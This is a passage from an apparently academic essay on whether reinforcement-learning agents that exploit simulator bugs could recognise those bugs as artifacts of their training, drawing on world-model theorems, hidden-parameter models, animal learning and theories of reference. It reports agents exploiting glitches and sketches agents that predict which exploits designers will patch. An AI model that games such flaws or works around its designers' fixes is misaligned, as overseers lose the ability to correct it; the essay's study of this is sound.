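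The argument therefore shows only that an agent cannot learn the designer's intention from the dynamics alone. An agent that knows something about designers could still make a well-founded guess, and one that has read the designer's notes could answer confidently.

### What a capable agent has to encode

A more ambitious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent must understand its world, and would therefore know which parts of it are bugs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports the first half of this claim with a proof that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition function, at least approximately.

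The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that its policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action for the same history and goal.

The main assumption is that the agent is competent at a range of goals. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of items in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

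An examiner can extract the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the gap in the wall lets the robot through with probability 0.3 at each push. The examiner offers the robot a choice of two goals. One is to turn left and then get through at most 5 times in the next 20 pushes. The other is to turn right and then get through more than 5 times. The chance of at most 5 successes is about 42%, so a perfect agent turns right. If the examiner raises the limit to 6, the chance of staying within it rises to 61%, and the agent turns left. The switch shows that the agent's choices depend on a success rate of about 6 in 20, or 0.3. By asking similar questions about every state and action, the examiner can reconstruct the whole transition function.

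For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate P̂ of a true probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. So an agent that succeeds at long sequences of tasks has to encode the gap fairly precisely. An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't have to, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities, even if it acts optimally.

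Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Later work has loosened some of the assumptions and cast doubt on others. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below a half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The second extension is strange because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals refer only to observations, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world.

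Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent cannot be competent at every goal if it chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone. For any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They replace the general guarantee with one for single transitions. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on the gap, it must encode the gap's probability accurately, even if it is wrong about the rest of the level. Their guarantee is also tighter. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 20, it limits the error to about 0.06, compared with 0.16 under the original theorem.

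None of these results helps the agent identify a bug. The examiner recovers a table of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Anna's and Ben's levels have the same transition function, so perfect agents trained in them would yield the same table. Deeper goals and lower failure rates make the probabilities more accurate, but the table still contains no information about where they came from.

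The table even leaves out some facts about causes inside the level. Suppose a lamp and a door always change in the same step. The transition function gives the probability that they change together, but Richens and colleagues point out that this function is almost always compatible with either one causing the other. They say they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows.

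A general agent will also have to encode any part of the training setup that shows up in the state, such as a reset that carries the robot back to the start whenever it touches the goal. But a trapdoor with the same effect would produce the same entries in the table.

### From exploiting the setup to modelling it

Exploiting a simulator's flaw does not imply that an agent has a model of its training, or knows in some sense that it is in a program with faults. An agent trained in Anna's level learns to exploit a bug. If it were trained in Ben's level instead, with the same random choices, it would learn to use a door, and its policy and internal states would be identical. If going through the wall meant that the agent in Anna's level had a model of its training, the agent in Ben's level would have one too, and nobody thinks an agent needs such a model to use a door.

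The Q-learning agent is a counterexample. It exploits Anna's bug perfectly, yet all it has learned about the short route is three numbers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an example from an actual simulator, whose engine used the simple Euler method. Some simulated creatures evolved to exploit the resulting errors by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies, which did not require them to represent Euler's method. After the researchers patched such flaws, the creatures evolved other ways of moving.

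The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't support the inference either, because most agents that exploit glitches pursue a single score. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer who starts out knowing nothing about an environment can learn about it from an agent's perfect policy for one reward. In an environment with n states and m actions, the amount is n log m. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, or 2 bits for the right action in each state, while the transition function contains 39,600 independent probabilities. Such a policy therefore reveals only a little about the environment, and the calculation doesn't cover the training process behind the environment.

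An agent that exploits a bug could still have a model of training. It might know that it is in a simulator and that designers forget collision meshes, and go through the wall for that reason. Its three steps would look the same as those of the agent with three numbers. Whether any existing system is like this is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how much language models know about their own situation.

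Some exploits are better evidence than others that an agent has a model of its training. Going through the wall after thousands of attempts is hardly evidence either way, because we would expect it of an agent with or without such a model. Suppose instead that an agent enters Anna's level for the first time, passes nine ordinary walls, and walks straight into the one without a mesh. If it does this in level after level, luck and trial and error are both poor explanations, and the agent must have got its information from somewhere else. It may have read the level's files and understood that somebody forgot a mesh. Or all the faulty walls in its earlier levels may have been slightly darker than the rest, and it has learned to walk into dark walls.

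## What an agent would need to represent a regularity as an artifact

Suppose an agent drives towards a wall that has no collision mesh, either because it has passed through dark walls before or because it has read the level's files. If the designer then adds a mesh but keeps the wall dark, an agent that relies on colour will hit the wall, while one that reads the files will go around it.

Only the agent that reads files seems to represent the gap as an artifact. That would mean it has an internal state that marks the gap as a product of how somebody built the setup, and that it uses this fact. We can break this down into five conditions:

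1. An alternative: the agent has met, or knows of, a world in which the regularity fails.
2. A source: it has an internal variable for whatever produces the regularity, such as the version of the physics engine.
3. A standard: it has some measure of how the world should behave, other than how the world does behave.
4. A place for itself: it counts its own observations and habits among the things the source has produced.
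5. A use: all this makes a difference to what it predicts or chooses.

A condition is worth including if an agent that meets the other four would still make a mistake for lack of it.

### A world in which the wall holds

Suppose an agent knows that an engine runs its world and that a designer wanted solid walls, but thinks no engine could provide them. It regards leaky walls as an engineer regards friction in a bearing, as unwanted but not the fault of any particular workshop. If someone moves this agent to a repaired engine, it will still expect to get through the wall. When it fails, it will suspect its motors, because it has no model of a world in which walls hold.

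An agent that blames the leak on this engine expects a different engine not to leak, so it needs some idea of the alternative. It doesn't need to have experienced that alternative, because an agent that understands code could work out from a single file what would happen if the mesh were present.

Agents that learn only from experience in one setup don't have this option. Simulated walking robots, for example, usually train under a rule that ends the episode when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when a research team removed the rule, the robot fell over immediately and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. A robot trained under the usual rule never experiences what it could do after a fall, so it can't learn from experience that the episode ends because of a line in the task definition.

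### Two versions of one engine

Experience of several worlds is more useful if the agent can work out which one it is in. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, gave this problem a standard form. They write the transition function as

T(s′ | s, a, θ)

where θ is a hidden parameter, one or more numbers that the agent can't observe. Its value is drawn at random at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next. Their example is swinging a bat. Bats differ in weight and length, and a player who has swung several needs only a swing or two to adjust to a new one.

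Now let θ be the version of the engine. Two versions are equally likely. Pushing against a certain wall gets the robot through 90% of the time in the leaky version and 2% of the time in the repaired one. By Bayes' rule, after one success the probability of the leaky version is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.978

After one failure it is

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.093

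Suppose each push takes 20 steps, the goal is 60 steps beyond the wall, and the way round takes 400. The last column of the table gives the expected number of steps for a robot that pushes once and goes round if that fails.

| Pushes so far | Probability of leaky version | Chance that the next push works | Expected steps with one more push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 46% | 264 |
| One success | 98% | 88% | 121 |
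| One failure | 9% | 10% | 385 |
| Two failures | 1% | 3% | 410 |

The best plan is to push at most twice and then go round. To an observer, the agent seems to be checking whether a known bug is still there.

A network with a running memory can learn to keep a belief about its environment without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. *VariBAD* (2019), which presents a method for learning this kind of behaviour, defines the agent's belief as a probability distribution over the possible reward and transition functions, given everything it has experienced so far. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports theoretical and experimental evidence that trained agents behave optimally on simple gambling tasks, though they may struggle when finding out which task they face takes a long, separate search.

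A variable for the engine also connects regularities that have the same cause. Suppose the leaky version has a ramp trick with the same success rates as the wall trick. An agent with the variable sees the ramp trick work once and raises its estimate for the wall from 46% to 88%. An agent without the variable keeps a separate record for each trick. Even if it meets the other conditions, having seen walls both hold and leak and knowing what the designer wanted, it leaves its estimate for the wall at 46% and has to test each trick again after every change of version.

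Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found a similar loss of accuracy in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. They varied the pole's mass and length, gave their method data from seven combinations, and then let it adjust to other combinations from 50 observations. When they instead pooled all the data in one model that ignored which pole it came from, the error in predicting changes in the pole's rate of rotation was about six times as large.

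A learner can only form such a variable for something that varies. This simulation always moved the cart and pole by explicit Euler steps, whichever pole it used. The numerical method was as much a product of the setup as the pole's length, but the learner could not tell from the data that the method might have been different.

### A standard the engine can fail to meet

The agent with two engine versions represents which world it is in, but not that anything is a bug. Suppose the designer wanted a swing gate at that spot that sticks now and then. The 90% version is then correct and the 2% version has a fault that jams the hinge, but every number in the table stays the same. The hidden parameter could equally be the weather or the weight of a bat.

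Suppose this agent has everything except a standard for correct behavior. It knows that people wrote both versions and that it learned its habits in the leaky one. But it has no reason to expect the next release to close holes rather than open gates, and it can't tell a tester which version to repair.

The agent can't use its own predictions as the standard for what counts as a bug, because it revises them whenever they turn out wrong. In Turner's terms, they are a theory rather than a specification, since a specification stays fixed and the program is changed to match it. An average over many versions of the engine is more stable, since one version that lets objects pass through walls would hardly change it. But an agent that used the average would call a secret door a fault just because most walls don't have one.

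### The agent's own place in the setup

Suppose an agent knows that the leak was a mistake and that its current level runs the repaired version, but doesn't know that it was trained in the leaky one. It puts a high value on driving at walls because it has got through them thousands of times, but it can't trace that value to those experiences. It may therefore treat its confidence as new evidence that this wall gives way. If it knew that the habit came from the leaky version, it could discount it.

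The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* does something like this. It distinguishes the environment its designer, Alice, had in mind when she wrote the reward from the one it is in now. In one test, some squares look like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. The two sensors always agreed in training, so Alice could have based the reward on either, and her choice doesn't show which to trust when they disagree. A robot that takes the reward literally drives to the ambiguous squares, while one that accounts for the conditions in which Alice wrote it goes to the target on which both sensors agree.

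The researchers gave the robot its description of the training environment, and the equations don't specify that the robot is the one doing the calculation. The same equations would work equally well for one robot reasoning about another robot's reward.

A human player can know that a hole in a game is a bug even though the game never trained her. An agent can therefore represent a regularity as an artifact of a setup that somebody made without including itself in its model. It needs to include itself only to represent the regularity as an artifact of its own setup.

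### Information that makes a difference

A network can also contain information about a regularity's source that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose an experimenter can read off the engine version, the designer's wishes and the agent's history from the network's activity, but no later part of the network uses them. The agent will keep driving into the repaired wall even though its network encodes the repair. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* mentions a real agent that observed information about its current trial but didn't use it to adjust its behaviour.

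Without this condition, almost any network would qualify. *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, a paper on consciousness, raises the same problem for the idea that representing a representation just means transforming it. Each layer of a neural network transforms the previous layer's output, so every layer would count.

The information needn't affect the agent's choices, as long as it affects its predictions. In the cart-pole task, the best action doesn't depend on the pole's mass or length, because the cart should always move left when the pole is falling left. An agent that has worked out the length will act the same as one that hasn't, but it will better predict how fast the pole falls. The information also doesn't have to make a difference every day, just as a person may know for years that a step is rotten and never need to avoid it.

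### From predicting a glitch to explaining it

Agents can meet some of these conditions without the others, so there are degrees between predicting a glitch and recognising it as an artifact of training. Each row of the table adds something to the one above.

| What the agent does | How we might put it into words | What it adds | What it still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the glitch | A push here usually gets through | A use | Expects the trick to work in any engine |
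| Treats it as an exception | Walls stop bodies, except here | A comparison with other walls | Doesn't know what the exception depends on |
| Treats it as dependent on the engine | A push gets through in the leaky version | An alternative and a source | Can't tell which version is faulty |
| Attributes it to a made setup | Somebody meant this wall to be solid | A standard | Trusts habits that came from the fault |
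| Attributes it to its own training setup | I push here because my training level had a fault | A place for itself | May be mistaken about what the designer wanted |

An agent that treats the gap as an exception already has an advantage, since it doesn't waste time pushing at every other wall. But it would treat an intended door the same way.

The rows are ordered by what the agent represents, but an agent needn't go through them in that order. A language model that has read that programmers left a hole in some game may attribute the hole to a setup that someone made, without having predicted the result of a push.

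Whether an internal variable is about an engine rather than a pattern in the observations depends on which theory of reference is correct. The wording in the table's second column is assumed to be fair.

### When exploits disappear

An agent can't get a standard for what counts as an artifact from the dynamics of a finished level. But designers often change a level while agents are still training in it, as when OpenAI's team put walls around the hide-and-seek arena. What they change depends on what they want, so the changes can give the agent evidence of what they intended.

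Suppose an agent plays through many releases of a game and finds shortcuts in each. The next release removed 80% of the shortcuts that went through solid-looking surfaces and 5% of those that went through what looked like doors. The agent now finds a new shortcut that takes 1,000 steps to practise and saves 320 steps per trip. It makes two trips before each release, so the shortcut saves 640 steps per release. If the removal rates hold, a shortcut through a solid-looking surface will save an average of 640/0.8 = 800 steps before it disappears, which is less than the practice takes. A shortcut through what looks like a door will save an average of 640/0.05 = 12,800 steps, so it is worth practising.

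The word "unintended" now has some predictive value because it sums up what the short-lived tricks have in common, though "goes through something solid-looking" would do nearly as well. The agent gets better evidence of a designer if it notices that tricks disappear after agents use them a lot and survive when agents leave them alone. A hole that closed through wear would close whether or not agents used it, while a designer closes it because she has seen agents going through it and doesn't like the result.

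Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to turn such events into evidence about what a person wants. They treat each intervention as a choice from a set of options, including ones the person never mentions. If somebody switches a robot off, for example, she could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that she preferred it to stop. They assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. Applied to a patch, with u₁ for how much the designer likes the agents' behaviour after the patch and u₀ for how much she likes it without one, the rule is

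Pr(patch) = exp(βu₁) / [exp(βu₁) + exp(βu₀)]

A larger β means a more reliable designer. If β is 1, she patches the hole with probability 95% if she would be 3 units happier with it closed, and 5% if she would be 3 units happier with it open. After seeing her patch it, an agent that started out undecided between these two cases should be 95% sure that she didn't want the hole.

An unpatched hole is much weaker evidence of what she wants, because she may not know about it. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options is unstated, the robot may be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that she has noticed the hole. If she dislikes it, it stays open with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81. If she likes it, the probability is 0.99. Seeing the hole still open therefore lowers the agent's probability that she dislikes it only from 50% to 45%.

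People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, have a robot infer from those surroundings what it shouldn't disturb. The assumption would be less safe in a game with bugs, where the designer has left the bugs in place along with the intended features. Designers may also keep something they regard as a flaw, as Baker and colleagues did with box surfing.

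### Memory across patches

Ordinary training discards most of this evidence. When a designer closes the hole in the wall, Q-learning gradually lowers its estimate of the value of driving forward until it matches the value of the long way round, and keeps no record that the estimate was higher. A belief about a hidden parameter doesn't help if the agent resets it at the start of each episode.

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, built an agent that carries information from one episode to the next. One network summarises each finished episode as a few numbers that stand for the hidden parameters. A second network, with a running memory, predicts the next episode's numbers from the sequence of summaries, and the policy acts on that prediction. Such an agent could learn that a repaired version tends to follow a leaky one. *Ada-Diffuser*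 (2026) also describes hidden parameters that change across episodes.

But Xie and colleagues assume that the parameters change by a rule of their own, p(z′ | z), in which the next value depends only on the present one. This suits the weather. A designer who patches what agents exploit needs a rule that includes the agent's past behaviour as well:

p(z′ | z, h)

where h is the history of what the agent did. To learn this rule, the agent would have to remember which tricks it used, how often it used them and which of them later stopped working, over enough releases for a pattern to appear. Its training would also have to reward it for results that come after a patch, or it would gain nothing by remembering.

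Animals manage part of this without language. If a tone regularly comes before a shock and then the shocks stop, a rat gradually stops freezing at the tone. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, the fear can return with time, after a single shock, or when the animal goes back to where it learned the fear, so researchers widely reject the prediction of classical learning theories that the old association is gone.

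One explanation is that the rat has inferred two states of the world, one with shocks and one without, much like two versions of an engine. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, reasoned that a sudden change would lead a rat to infer a new state, whereas a gradual one would alter the old memory. They gave rats three tones with shocks, and the next day 24 more tones. One group got no shocks that day, another got five that came further and further apart, and a third got five that came closer and closer together. No group got shocks with the last nine tones. A day later each rat received two shocks without a tone, and the following day the researchers tested its reaction to the tone.

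| Shocks during the 24 tones | Time spent freezing at the end of the 24 tones | Time spent freezing at the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 54% |
| Further and further apart | 26% | 32% |
| Closer and closer together | 23% | 56% |

If an artificial learner worked the same way, it would keep memories of two versions when a hole closed overnight. If the hole instead shrank a little every day, the learner might keep only one, and so have no record of a patch.

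Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, dispute the idea of inferred states. They taught mice that either of two tones, A and B, brought sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard only A for five days, without sugar, and after that only B, with sugar on half the trials. If the mice had inferred a new state during those five days, they should have kept the old memory of A. But when both tones were rewarded again after further sessions without any sugar, the mice relearned A more slowly than B. Jeong and colleagues propose that mice store how often a given tone came before a reward, and update this figure only when a reward arrives. On this account, sugar that came without A weakened the memory of A.

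On this account, a mouse can lose interest in a tone and quickly regain it without representing two worlds, because it keeps the old association while its estimate of the reward rate falls and rises. So an agent's return to the wall trick as soon as the hole reopens doesn't by itself show that it has a variable for the engine.

### Intentions without language

A rat that inferred a state without shocks would still not need to represent the experimenter. To infer from a trick no longer working that somebody didn't want it to work, a learner needs some grasp of intention. Experiments with animals suggest that a limited grasp of intention doesn't require language.

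*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person would pass food to a chimpanzee through a panel but sometimes did not. In some trials the person was unwilling and teased the chimpanzee with the food, and in matching trials the person was clumsy and dropped it. The food and the person's gaze followed much the same path in both. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) adapted this design for dogs and reached the conclusion in their title, *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*. In another design, the experimenter placed a marker on one box on purpose and dropped it on another by accident. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* reports that young children, chimpanzees and orangutans all chose the deliberately marked box more often, but that a similar study with chimpanzees had negative results.

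These animals could watch a person act, and they had lived among other animals with aims. An agent in a simulator sees only that a wall has become solid. It would have to use the pattern of patches to infer that there is a designer and what she wants.

A learner without language could probably learn to represent a regularity as an artifact, at least in part. After enough releases, it could form a variable that predicts which new tricks will disappear, including tricks unlike any it has met, and that takes account of how much agents use them. It could also learn to distinguish a patch aimed at a trick from a rewrite that happens to break it, if tricks broken by accident tend to come back. But the experiments on animals and hidden parameters each cover only part of this process, and none shows a learner combining the parts.

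### How much is necessary

On a demanding view, even that learner wouldn't represent anything as an artifact. A simulator is a representation, of a warehouse for example, and a specification represents how a program should behave. To regard a hole as a fault, the agent has to represent one of these and understand that the hole conflicts with it. Psychologists call this metarepresentation, which *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?* describes as the ability to represent how reality relates to mere representations of it. The demanding view requires the agent to represent a representation *as* a representation, which *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes from just representing it. At about four, children generally pass a related test, which requires understanding that a doll will look for an object where she last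 saw it and not where it is now.

On this view, an agent can represent something as an artifact of its own training only if it meets all five conditions, and the standard it uses must be something it believes a designer wants.

A deflationary view requires less of the agent. Butterfill and Apperly argue in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* that infants, chimpanzees and scrub-jays may track, within limits, what others see, know and believe without representing beliefs as such. To track something, an agent needs only a process that reliably depends on it.

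Dharna and colleagues describe a program that seems to have done this with two robots in training. The program set the forces on their joints and received a larger reward when the gap between their scores was wider. It pushed one robot hard and the other gently. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart, but the robots may have begun to move differently, so that the current state was enough to identify each one. If so, the program kept track of which robot it faced without needing to represent the robots as persisting over time.

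Applied to glitches, the deflationary view keeps the alternative, the source and the use. It replaces the standard with a record of what tends to get removed, and the agent doesn't have to represent itself. This is enough to explain why an agent tests a wall twice and gives up, or doesn't bother to practise a trick that won't last.

Defining an artifact as a regularity that gets removed gives different results from defining it as one that nobody intended. Suppose a studio takes out a snow level every January, as planned, and later abandons the game with dozens of bugs unfixed. An agent that only tracks removals will classify the snow level as a bug and the remaining bugs as features. This doesn't matter when the agent is deciding which shortcuts to practise, but if asked to list the game's faults, it will include the snow level and omit the remaining bugs.

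## Whether a state inside an agent can refer to the simulator

A frog snaps at flies, but also at an air-gun pellet that crosses its view in the right way. The same brain state triggers the snap both times, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that state represents. If it represents flies, the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, the frog is right, even though the pellet isn't food.

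An agent's internal states raise the same problem. Suppose a robot charges at walls from a fixed distance, fast enough to tunnel through every thin wall, while thick walls stop it. After training, a state in its network, S, becomes active whenever a thin wall is ahead and makes the robot charge. S could mean "gap", "thin wall" or "collision failure". One of the five conditions for representing a regularity as an artifact is having a variable for whatever produces the regularity. If S means only "gap" or "thin wall", it isn't such a variable.

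Now the designer turns on collision checks along the robot's whole path. The robot can no longer pass through thin walls, but S still becomes active in front of them, and the robot crashes. Whether S was wrong about the wall depends on what S represented.

### Information, dependence and function

*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that, in Fred Dretske's theory, a state carries information about a property if the two go together as a matter of law. During training, S went together with thin walls, with getting through them and with missed collisions, so it carried information about all three. The theory also has trouble explaining mistakes. If S carries information about a missed collision only when the probability of one, given S, is 1, then S can never be active without one. Dretske suggested that a learning period settles what a state means, which allows for mistakes afterwards.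 But thin walls and missed collisions always occurred together while this robot was learning, so that period can't settle which of them S means.

Jerry Fodor also thought that causes alone don't settle what a state represents. On a dark night, a horse can make somebody think "cow", but only because cows cause that thought. Cows would still cause it if nobody ever mistook a horse for a cow. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and concluded that the thought is about cows. A fly triggers the frog's snap only by being a small, dark, moving thing, so on his account that is what the frog's state represents. Similarly, missed collisions activate S only because they happen at thin walls. After the repair there are no missed collisions, but thin walls still activate S. S therefore means "thin wall", and it correctly represented the wall that stopped the robot.

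Ruth Millikan instead determines a state's meaning by looking at whatever uses it. A chapter called *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses help the monkeys survive when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, so that is what each call means. The frog's snap helps when it catches food, so the frog's state represents food and misrepresents the pellet. Charging helps the robot when it gets through, so S means something like "gap" and is wrong after the repair. An intended door that looked like a thin wall would have helped the robot just as much, which is a reason to leave the collision failure out of the meaning of S.

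Millikan's account does allow a state to be about a failure, if some part of the agent succeeds only when that failure has occurred. Suppose another agent writes reports about walls and gets a reward only when the designer confirms that she meant the wall to be solid. The state that triggers a report does its job only at faulty walls, so it means "faulty wall" and is wrong when a secret door triggers it. The agent may make this mistake often, because it can't tell Anna's forgotten mesh from Ben's secret door by walking through the wall. The state still means "faulty wall", because a state can have a function and often fail to perform it.

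### What gives a network's states a function

A frog's brain got its functions from evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who hold such theories usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, whether by natural selection or some other natural process of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that training can play the same role for a language model. The function of the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, would come from their role in reducing the loss, a measure of the model's errors.

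The comparison is closest for evolutionary algorithms like Feldt's, which keep some candidates and discard others. Most networks are trained by repeatedly adjusting a single set of weights, with no competing candidates. We can still ask which effect of S led training to strengthen it. For the charging robot, the effect was reaching the goal sooner.

This makes content depend on history. Philosophers discuss an imaginary "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that forms by chance and so has no evolutionary past. The equivalent for networks would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match the charging robot's. Both networks would drive the same way, and nobody could tell them apart by examining the weights, but on a strictly historical account only the trained one would represent anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Nicholas Shea's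 less strict view, on which a system without the right past can acquire content once it learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure.

History may also leave the content unsettled. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem, in which a theory allows several contents, such as "prey", "flying insect" and "black dot", where science and common sense call for one. The problem threatens the reading of S as "gap". An intended door would have served the robot equally well, but its training contained no such doors, so every success that shaped S came from a collision the simulator failed to detect.

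*How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes an empirical test for choosing between theories, because philosophers' intuitions about frogs conflict. Bergman (2024) suggests that some indeterminacy is acceptable. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether S means "gap" or "missed collision", in which case S isn't definitely about the simulator.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

An agent that could reason in something like a language might still be unable to refer to its simulator. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument in 1981 that seems to have this result. He imagined a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that feeds it the signals of an ordinary life. It has been there all its life, and there is no one outside for it to talk to. The argument goes roughly like this:

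1. A word refers to a kind of thing only through the right sort of causal contact with that kind of thing.
2. The brain's use of "vat" comes from the computer's simulated vats. It has had no such contact with real ones.
3. So by "vat" the brain means simulated vats, or nothing.
4. So the brain's thought "I am a brain in a vat" isn't true, since it isn't a simulated brain in a simulated vat.
5. The thought is also false for anyone who isn't in a vat, so no one in either situation can think it truly.

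Putnam supported the first step with another imaginary case. In it, a distant planet has lakes of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, even if they know no chemistry.

Critics object that Putnam's argument implies that we can't know what our own words mean. If "vat" means one thing inside the vat and another outside it, we would have to know where we are to know what we mean. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) replies that a causal theory of reference needn't have this consequence, but that Putnam's way of arguing for such a theory does.

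Applied to an agent confined to one simulator, the argument implies that the agent can't even think about its physics engine, let alone know which regularities are bugs. Suppose the agent has an inner sentence that we would translate as "my physics engine has a bug". If its simulated world contains computers, its word for a program refers to what runs on those. If not, the word may refer to nothing. The agent could describe the passable wall in perfect detail, but it couldn't think, even falsely, that the engine was the cause.

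### Referring to something outside the simulated world

The engine causes everything the agent observes, but that doesn't explain why any particular state would refer to the engine. The engine causes the agent's "wall" states and its "goal" states alike, and so does the computer's power supply. Chalmers (2003) makes a related complaint about Putnam's theory in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. Even if reference requires a causal connection, we still need to know which kind is enough. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. The word had many causal connections with fires but referred to nothing.

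A state could single out the engine by tracking changes in it. One example is the variable that tracks whether an agent is in the leaky version or the repaired one. On Dretske's full definition, a signal carries no information about something that was already certain without it, so no state can carry information about an engine that never changes.

Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, describes another possible point of contact. He imagines rational beings in a simulated environment whose thoughts run in a separate program. They discover the laws of their environment, look inside their heads and find an empty box. Simulated robots usually have this structure, since the engine simulates their motors while their policy runs outside it. A scientist in such a world would find commands reaching her motors from no source she could detect. This would be evidence of something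 outside her world, though Chalmers expects her to conclude that she has a non-material mind.

A description can also fix reference without direct contact. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet. "The planet that disturbs Uranus" referred to Neptune before anyone had identified it. An agent might likewise refer to its simulator as "whatever produces all this". But a description can fail to refer to anything, as when Le Verrier later explained Mercury's orbit by a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

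A defender of Putnam could say that the agent learned "produces" from simulated events, such as one box pushing another, so the word covers only those. Chalmers disagrees because he thinks the meanings of names and words for natural kinds, such as "brain" and "water", depend on the speaker's surroundings, but those of more general words, such as "cause", "belief" and "computer", do not. Someone who has always been in a simulation may be unable to think "I am a brain in a vat", but she can think that her experiences come from a computer simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* surveys the continuing debate over whether such restatements succeed.

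Even if Chalmers is right, the description "whatever produces all this" doesn't identify anything as a bug, because it would apply equally to the deepest laws of a universe that nobody made. To think of the passable wall as a bug, the agent needs a description like "something the maker of this world didn't want", which requires the idea of a maker with wishes. A Q-learning agent with only a table of numbers has no descriptions at all.

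Agents trained on human text may be able to refer to the simulator by using words as the people who wrote that text use them. Someone who has never seen a physics engine can talk about one because she learned the term from people who had, and a language model learned it from manuals and bug reports. If a designer then puts the model into the wall task, its position resembles a case that Chalmers treats separately from lifelong confinement. In that case, someone who was connected to a simulation yesterday and seems to be gambling in Las Vegas is wrong about where she is, but she still means the real Las Vegas by the name because her words keep the connections they had before. The model's word "bug" also has a history outside the simulator, so Putnam's argument doesn't show that the model can't use it to refer to faults in the code.

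It is less clear that the model's own states have this meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that public words get their meaning from the beliefs, intentions and concepts of the people who use them. A printed manual also contains the words "physics engine", but the printed marks have no meaning of their own. For a model's internal states to have such meaning, they must have some natural relation to the things they are about. Training on code might supply one. If a model were rewarded for repairing faulty collision code, and some internal state helped it by becoming active at the faults, then on Millikan's account that state would have the function of marking them.

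### Bugs and laws in a world made of bits

Chalmers thinks that a simulated wall is real for someone who has always lived with it. He divides the idea that we live in a simulation into claims about what physical things are made of, how our minds relate to them, and who created them. On this view, tables in a simulated universe exist and are made of bits, just as tables in ours are made of atoms. He also holds that the creators need not have intended the computation as a simulation, as long as its parts affect one another in the right way and it connects in the right way to somebody's experience.

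Chalmers also considers simulations that, like robotics simulators, leave out atoms. The computer might keep track only of large objects, such as a table of a certain shape with a book on it. The inhabitants would be right about tables, but any belief they had in atoms would be false. An agent trained only in a physics engine has no beliefs about atoms, so it would not make this mistake.

If Chalmers is right, a wall that lets a robot through and a wall that stops it are both real features of the robot's world. The same computation underlies both. Calling one of them a bug means that the creators wanted something else, which is a claim about how the world came to be, not what it is made of. An inhabitant couldn't learn from her world's physics which of its laws were mistakes, but the question would have an answer, and she could ask it, since words like "cause" and "belief" mean the same to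 her as to her creators.

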